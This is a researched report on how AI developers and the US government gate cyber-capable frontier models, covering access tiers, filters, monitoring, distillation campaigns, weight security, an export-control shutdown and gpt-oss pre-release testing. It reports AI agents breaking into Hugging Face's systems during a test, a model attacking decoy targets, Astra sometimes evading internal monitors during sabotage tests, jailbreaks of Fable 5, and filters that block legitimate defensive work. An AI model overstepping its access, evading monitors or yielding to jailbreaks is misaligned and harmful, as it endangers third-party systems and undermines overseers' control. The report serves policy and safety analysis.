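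- the model can find zero-day flaws and build working exploits (code that uses a flaw to attack), at every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help
- the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a general goal

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, but OpenAI worried that the training data might have contained some of the answers. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-day flaws that it found during the test. In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

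OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, then launched the model on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its programme for vetted defenders. In late November OpenAI was still working on that. Only organisations in the higher tier, Daybreak Red, could use Astra with reduced refusals.

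OpenAI warned that the safeguards could also slow or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). When that happens, a ChatGPT user may get a chance to review the action, but a task sent through the API stops.

Anthropic reorganised its own scheme in October. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, and members of Project Glasswing moved to the highest. The table compares the two companies' arrangements in late 2026.

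| Tier | Who may apply | What it permits | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard use | No special approval | Secure coding, code review and patching | Standard safeguards on every model |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work with fewer refusals on several models, though not on Astra | Identity check; individuals also need a hardware security key |
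| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attack testing with fewer refusals, including on Astra | Separate approval and stronger verification |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis and checking of flaws | Identity check and account security |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attack testing and exploit development | Evidence of expertise, background checks, up to 75 users |
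| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Attack testing of critical systems such as power grids | Review together with the US government, up to 25 users |

### How the layers of gating work

Applicants must pass an identity check before they get any special access. An individual applying to Anthropic shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. These checks keep out people who want to stay anonymous and make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. OpenAI's hardware keys stop a thief who has only a password. These measures do not reveal what an approved person intends, so a spy or a dishonest employee may pass.

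Tiers match permissions to the user's work, so that somebody who analyses malware does not also get help with attacking a power grid. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compared tiers on a set of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users in Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Daybreak Blue made little difference on these requests because it removes only the filters around the model, which can block routine defensive work. Without the filters, the model still refuses most of the riskiest requests because OpenAI trained it to.

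Filters and trained refusals act on individual requests. The filters are often classifiers, programs that categorize material and flag signs of misuse. Both safeguards stop an ordinary user who asks outright for help with an attack. Their main difficulty is that attackers and defenders often need the same thing. Code that proves a flaw is real may also exploit it, so a strict filter blocks both groups. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across frontier models. Identity checks and access tiers help because they give the company information about the user that the request does not contain.

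Monitoring covers many requests together, often after the model has answered. It can expose a user who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking questions, or a group of accounts that send similar prompts. Monitoring depends on stored records, so Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it retain their data, with exemptions for some organisations' internal use. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts that it considers higher-risk.

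Rate limits cap how much an account can do in a given time. They slow anyone trying to attack many targets or collect enough answers to copy a model's abilities, but someone who needs only one working exploit can stay below them. Anthropic also caps the number of people with access. If an organisation exceeds the cap in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose their special access until it complies.

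When a company detects misuse, it can suspend the account or reduce its permissions, which stops further harm but cannot take back an exploit that the user already has. Suspension matters because refusals sometimes fail. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

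1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

A refusal rate above 90% offers limited protection if the same person can keep trying, although real attempts are not independent and the other layers would catch some of them.

### Bypassed safeguards and unauthorised actions

In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. On 2 June it still had not developed them, yet it released Fable 5 on 9 June. This seems to have been possible partly because Anthropic accepted a broad filter, which is easier to build than one that separates attackers from defenders. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was deliberately conservative at launch, so Fable 5 would also block some legitimate security work.

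Checks on users also don't prevent harm that a model causes without a malicious user. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, while running a cyber test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later simulated the situation with decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. However, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

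### Copying a hosted model by distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access in China, and it alleges that the firms went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

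The 16 million exchanges averaged about 700 per account, which a busy programmer might also reach, so a rate limit on each account would have done little. Anthropic had to look for similar prompts across many accounts. It has built classifiers for this, shares technical evidence with other developers and cloud companies, and has tightened checks on the education, research and start-up accounts that fraudsters most often exploited.

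Anthropic has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these firms and supports American export controls on chips. It traced the accounts partly through internet addresses and request data, but its statement does not include the underlying records. The three firms do not seem to have replied publicly. In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba, which had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who argues that distillation is common throughout the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold back China's progress. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method, so the argument that it is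 common does not answer the charge about fraudulent accounts.

American security agencies repeated the accusation in September. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six firms and alleges that DeepSeek distilled American models to train V3 and R1.

In a later report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of secretly using Claude and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Anthropic also claimed that Zhipu, another of the firms, had tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities but found its defences too difficult to overcome and turned to the older Opus 4.6. This is some evidence that safeguards can discourage distillation, although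 it comes from the company that built them.

Filtering cyber requests still leaves much of the relevant skill open to copying. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber abilities to its strength in coding and reasoning, both of which the February campaigns targeted. Anthropic could not block coding questions without making Claude useless to many paying customers. Restricting a model to a few hundred vetted organisations gives better protection, because the developer has far fewer accounts to watch.

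### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights bypasses every layer. The research organisation RAND has proposed five levels of security for model weights. The lowest should stop amateurs, the middle one should stop criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders, and the highest should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

OpenAI's safety overview mentions stricter isolation for Astra and encryption of its checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. It does not place these measures on RAND's scale, so readers cannot tell from it which attackers OpenAI expects to stop. A developer can admit more users to a hosted model without making more copies of the weights, but it may need more copies to serve the model through other companies. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through Amazon, Google, Microsoft and its own API, and any cloud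 company that holds a copy of the weights has to protect it too.

### Who gets the tools and who decides

Axios's main objection to gating is the power it gives Anthropic and OpenAI. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also depend on these two companies for access to the best models. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Both companies were considering a stock market listing, and they could present selective access as a safety measure while also charging for it.

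The first defenders to benefit were mostly large and well connected. All 11 named launch partners of Project Glasswing were based in the United States, and many foreign operators of critical infrastructure had to wait until June. Even then, only about 200 organisations had access, while Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. The rules for Red Team Access are a further obstacle for small security firms. A testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof must be at least a year old, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates and show evidence of recent work.

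Gating also restricts outside researchers. An independent researcher can apply only for the lowest tier at Anthropic and normally only for Daybreak Blue at OpenAI, so they cannot readily check what Astra does with fewer refusals. A university can apply as an organisation, but Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. AISI's evaluation shows that independent tests are possible under gating, though a government institute can arrange them much more easily than a small research group can.

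Anthropic argues that people benefit from Project Glasswing without using the model, because many organisations run the software that its partners repair. This is convincing for a program like Firefox, if users install the updates. It is less convincing for a hospital's badly configured network, which no outside partner is scanning. The shortage of people to write fixes also supports expanding access gradually, since maintainers were already struggling with the flaws they had. But companies can often repair their own code faster than volunteers can repair open-source code. In three weeks, users of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that ran on the weaker Opus 4.7, fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Firms outside Project Glasswing probably could have made good use of a stronger model.

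OpenAI agrees that defenders need wide access and offers some of it indirectly. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a scheme in which approved security companies use the restricted models on behalf of clients, who get no direct access. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic also widened access through security partners and created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers. Small organisations can get help through security companies without passing the checks themselves, but they have to buy it from those that Anthropic or OpenAI has approved, which adds to those companies' advantage.

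Anthropic suggested when it launched Project Glasswing that an independent body might eventually run such work. In late 2026 the two companies still decided most applications themselves, though Anthropic reviewed those for its highest tier with the US government. That review gives a public authority some say over who receives the strongest tools, but it does little to reassure foreign defenders whose own governments have no part in it.

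## The US government's 2026 controls on access to frontier models

In June 2026 the US government tried two very different ways of controlling access to frontier models. On 2 June President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which officials would use a secret test of hacking ability to choose which models to examine before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, and Anthropic shut both models down worldwide. The department relied on export-control law, which it had first extended to AI models in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule.

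### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule revised the existing controls on advanced chips and added one on the weights of certain closed models. The new control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted published weights.

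Controls on chips and weights support each other, because a foreign government needs both to run a model itself. A licence requirement lets officials consider the recipient before the weights leave the country. It is useless for weights that anyone can already download, which is a practical reason to exempt them. The rule also did not restrict hosted access.

Kumar and Manning estimate that no model had passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, so the control was aimed at future models. Oddly, a developer might need a licence to send such a model's weights to one data centre abroad, but not to publish them worldwide. This exemption for publishing weights is tolerable while open-weight models are well behind closed ones, but much less so once they catch up.

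Companies had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, BIS announced that it was withdrawing the rule because it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries it placed in a second tier. The head of the agency told his staff not to enforce it.

Accounts of the rule's legal status differ. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that Trump rescinded it as soon as he returned to office, perhaps confusing it with Executive Order 14110. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* dates the rescission to May 2025. But the Commerce Department told GAO, Congress's auditor, that it had only begun to rescind the rule, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS sent the White House a final rule on the matter on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws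 AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). A mid-year review by the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) still found no formal rescission.

The rule therefore remained in the regulations in mid-2026, but BIS was not enforcing it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that BIS's instruction to staff not to enforce the rule itself counts as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit rules to Congress. BIS had not submitted the instruction.

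### A classified test and a voluntary scheme

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), contains no compute threshold. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The results determine which models count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director makes the final decision after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

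A participating developer can ask whether a model in development would be covered. If it would be, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners get early access to help them protect critical infrastructure, much as in Project Glasswing. The lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) reports that a May draft allowed the government 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14.

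The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the order sets no penalty for staying out of the scheme, but warns that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or to be chosen as trusted partners.

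The disclaimer also restricts officials only when they act under that section. Another section preserves agencies' authority under existing law, so the Commerce Department could still use its export-control powers.

The agencies finalised the framework in August 2026 but kept it secret, so outsiders do not know which tasks are in the benchmark or what score a model must reach to be covered. The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, although the order itself calls for a benchmark for AI models in general.

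The exemption has a practical case because the scheme assumes staged release, first to the government, then to selected partners and finally to the public. Developers who publish weights often skip the middle stage, and a voluntary scheme could not stop them from publishing anyway. But early testing matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because a test in the month before publication could still change the developer's decision.

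### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

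The government learned of Amazon's report. Rozenshtein summarises the administration's account of what followed, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. In that account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort. Sacks described the jailbreak as serious enough to make a cyber weapon work.

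At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

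The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also applied to foreigners in the United States, such as a Canadian working in Chicago on a temporary visa. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone within hours.

Anthropic disputed the evidence the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with such a weakness, no frontier developer could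 release anything new. It later reported that all eight other models it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

This argument is about marginal risk, and if Anthropic's tests are right, it is strong for the flaws in Amazon's report. It does not show whether the same technique would have worked on harder tasks, where Fable 5 might have done things the other models could not. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, and the government does not seem to have published its own evidence.

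Britain's AI Security Institute had reported a more worrying jailbreak. Its red-team lead, Xander Davies, wrote on 9 June that his team had needed only a few hours to develop one that produced malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of work, it could sometimes produce several steps of malicious action, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic could still truthfully say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but its claim that every jailbreak disclosed to it was benign or minor is harder to reconcile with Davies's account. It is unclear whether the British result influenced the order.

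On 26 June, after two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government had approved the organisations that would use it.

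OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 on the same day. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which quotes the announcement without naming the company, reports that the developer showed the government its models' capabilities and then, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. The company called this a short-term step while it helped the administration develop the framework under the June order. Officials do not seem to have needed a licence requirement, though OpenAI had good reason to agree, having just seen a competitor lose two models for two weeks.

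Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warning of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

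Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. This explanation does not give other developers a standard to meet.

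### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which BIS can tell a single company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. It takes effect without the public consultation that a general rule requires, and BIS had used the same tool to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown, he cited two legal provisions:

- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence uses or users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.
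- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.

Neither provision fits the order well. The first concerns particular countries, but the order covered Canadians and Japanese as well as Russians. On the second, four members of the House asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A more basic problem is that the department treated access to a hosted model as an export.

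For people inside the United States, the department needed the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's home country. If Anthropic gave the weights of Mythos 5 to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, that would plausibly be a deemed export to Canada, since the weights are the technology itself. But a Canadian customer who asks Fable 5 a question receives only its answer, and the weights stay on the server.

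BIS's earlier positions support the view that hosted access is not an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. These opinions were still on its website in June 2026. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that the House thought BIS needed new authority, although legislators sometimes confirm powers that an agency already has.

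The government's best argument is that a model's output can itself be controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information required to develop, produce or use controlled items. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user such information, the company would have released it to that user, whether or not the weights had moved. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who tries to get a model to write code for a missile guidance system. Hosted access that produced such code would be dangerous even if the weights stayed in the United States.

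This argument supports controls on particular answers much better than a ban on all of them, since most of what Fable 5 wrote had nothing to do with weapons. Rozenshtein observes that the department would have to justify the wider ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which the parties disputed. Lutnick's letter also applied to the models as a whole and did not specify which controlled items their answers would help anyone make.

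The government could also argue that distillation can turn access into a gradual transfer of the technology. Anthropic's own complaints about Chinese laboratories lend this some support. The Harvard essay points out in reply that the deemed-export rule does not cover the machine-readable object code that customers of ordinary software receive, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. This is a good answer for an ordinary customer but less convincing for a network of thousands of accounts built to copy a model. However, the government could target such a network with a much narrower rule.

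Other legal routes had problems too. Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute behind them does not allow restrictions on "informational materials", a category that may include a model's answers. The Diffusion Rule had created a control category for model weights, 4E091 according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Even if BIS enforced it, the category would not cover Fable 5's users, who never receive the weights. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical criteria and put models in a temporary category for items it has not yet classified. Developers would then know which models were covered, but BIS would still have to show that hosted access is an export.

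Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company that employed Canadian developers in Canada and used Fable 5 to build its products, sued the US government on 23 June. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion argued that the department had exceeded its authority under several statutes, including the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case after the government withdrew the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

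As a result, no court ruled on whether hosted access is an export. On these arguments, the department had a reasonable claim over employees who handle weights but a weak one over ordinary customers. The outcome does not prevent the department from sending a similar letter to another developer.

### Testing capability or counting compute

A cyber test identifies models that are good at hacking more accurately than a compute threshold does. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 had already shown that training compute can rank models badly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same underlying model, and so essentially the same training compute, but their users could do very different things with them. A compute threshold misses that difference, and so would a test of the underlying model. Evaluators therefore have to test each version with its safeguards in place, as CAISI did with Fable 5.

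The June order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help design a pathogen might not be covered. A compute threshold would at least flag it for closer examination if the training run was large enough.

Compute thresholds are much more open than a classified benchmark, since anybody can read the number in the law. Keeping the benchmark secret prevents developers from training a model on its questions and attackers from learning which abilities worry the government most. But outside researchers cannot tell whether the test is any good or whether the NSA applies it consistently.

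The NSA could keep the test questions secret and still publish the level of success that makes a model covered and the kinds of task it uses, much as AISI described its simulated attacks. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers, but does not require the agencies to explain their decisions to the public.

A compute threshold is also easier to plan around than a capability test, which gives no firm answer before training. The June order reduces this uncertainty by allowing early consultation and limiting the government's access to 30 days. The export order gave Anthropic and its customers no such notice. Writers in Lawfare argue that foreign users' trust will be hard to regain, and report that a Japanese laboratory advertised its new model as free of "the risk of export controls".

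Tests of safeguards need a published standard too, because testers will keep finding jailbreaks. Anthropic has proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the technique in Amazon's report would score low on at least the first measure. Davies's jailbreak might score higher if it worked for a broad range of attacks. Companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so an independent body should set the score at which a government acts.

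Officials can misuse a capability test for political ends more easily than a fixed compute threshold. A legislature could choose a threshold with one company in mind, but it would have to act in public, and the threshold would also apply to competitors with models of the same size. With a secret test, officials could treat two similar models differently without anyone outside government noticing. The order also gives developers no rights they could enforce in court.

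In February and March 2026, Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. The company had refused to allow unrestricted military use of Claude, citing mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had acted illegally. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (quoted in Huamani, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She also called the record that the government submitted to justify its actions "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

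In September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result in a separate, narrower case. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided panel found the Pentagon justified in citing national security concerns to exclude Claude from its supply chain.

Neither ruling concerned the export order. Hegseth publicly celebrated that order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, so it is reasonable to suspect selective treatment. But Amazon had raised a specific security concern with officials, they asked OpenAI to limit a release two weeks later, and they lifted the order once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. The public evidence does not establish that the order was a political punishment.

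The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick asked whether the department had tested every model against the same standard and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Congress could require equal testing, written reasons and a quick appeal to a judge who can see classified evidence, either in one of the bills that would let the government block a model or in a new one. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

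## gpt-oss: testing a model before its weights are published

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Because published weights cannot be recalled, OpenAI had to test for misuse before the release. It trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then compared that version with its own hosted models and with other companies' open-weight models. The comparison with other open models relies on the concept of marginal risk, which researchers had developed into a method of analysis the year before.

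### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask how much open-weight models add to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. A language model may describe a dangerous pathogen accurately, but this adds little if the same description is on Wikipedia. Their method has six steps:

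1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences, perhaps using the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

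Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. The first was sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made these with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000. Open image models made the problem worse because someone could adapt a model to a particular person and share it with people who had no technical skill. Restricting the models was no longer practical because many could run on a phone or laptop. Kapoor and colleagues found documented victims and judged the marginal risk considerable.

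The second case was automated searching for software flaws. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had tools for this, defenders used the same tools, and no attacker was known to have succeeded with an open model. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in 2026, which is a good reason to recheck the second assumption.

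They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies were not necessarily wrong, but they had not shown that open models increased the risk. A lack of studies showing added risk is weak evidence that a model is safe, particularly if nobody has tested it yet.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not enough to decide whether to publish a model. It does not include a way to weigh the risks of publishing against the benefits. For example, a hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to a developer, and a scientist can repeat an experiment after a company has retired the hosted model used in the original. The framework also does not cover risks that nobody has thought of.

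### NTIA's recommendation in 2024

Executive Order 14110 asked the Commerce Department for a report on open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) delivered it in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA considered restricting the weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, or accepting and promoting openness. It chose monitoring and advised the government not to restrict weights "at this time".

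NTIA's fact sheet limits the advice to "currently available systems", the strongest of which included Llama 3.1 405B, released the same month. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's view that quantifying marginal risks and benefits is "extremely difficult", even with perfect predictions of a model's performance. NTIA also admitted that it had "relatively little insight" into future models. It wanted the government to collect evidence and be ready to act on it. It is therefore a mistake to cite the report as finding that open weights are safe in general.

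President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and no American law then required a developer to test a model before publishing its weights. The European duties for models with systemic risk had just begun to apply when OpenAI released gpt-oss, but probably did not cover it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the training run for the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. On Clark's 2024 assumptions about chip speed and utilisation, that comes to

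(2.1 × 10^6) × (2.88 × 10^18) ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

which is below the European threshold of 10^25.

### Why OpenAI made its own model more dangerous

The larger model has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token, and runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes. OpenAI released both under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, so anyone who can rent an 80-gigabyte chip can run and modify the larger model.

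Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that such tests are flawed because a determined attacker will not use the model as released. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer, while a version that OpenAI had trained further scored above OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts.

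OpenAI assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could train gpt-oss further but could not build an equally good model from scratch. OpenAI then took the attacker's role and used its most effective training methods to make one version for biology and another for hacking, neither of which it released.

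OpenAI wanted to know whether such an attacker could bring the model up to the High level of its Preparedness Framework, one level below Critical, which Astra reached in 2026. In biology, a model is at the High level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would substantially advance what people could do in biology with open models, and only this second question concerns marginal risk.

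### The biology tests

OpenAI gave the biology version a web browser and trained it on specialist material, including laboratory procedures with errors inserted by another model. The company used four main tests of its own. The table combines results from Wallace and colleagues' study and the model card. The open models are DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and o3 is a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High.

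| Test | Task | Expert score | gpt-oss-120b after further training | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 63% (80th percentile) | Above the experts and one point above o3 | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Long-form questions | Written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 | Within the margin of error of all three |
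| ProtocolQA | Correct an error in a published laboratory procedure | 42% (median) | Below the experts and o3 | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Correct an error in an unpublished procedure | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts and o3 | Significantly above all three |

The model did well on questions answerable from wide reading and worse on those that need laboratory experience. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to test the second kind. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had used that were not available online, then wrote three questions about errors in each. Twelve other experts answered the questions to provide human scores for comparison.

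OpenAI had the model answer the questions on the tacit-knowledge test many times and took the most common answers, but this did not improve its score. This is some reassurance that users could not make a safe model dangerous by using more compute at inference, but it covers only that method and that test, the only one on which OpenAI reports trying it.

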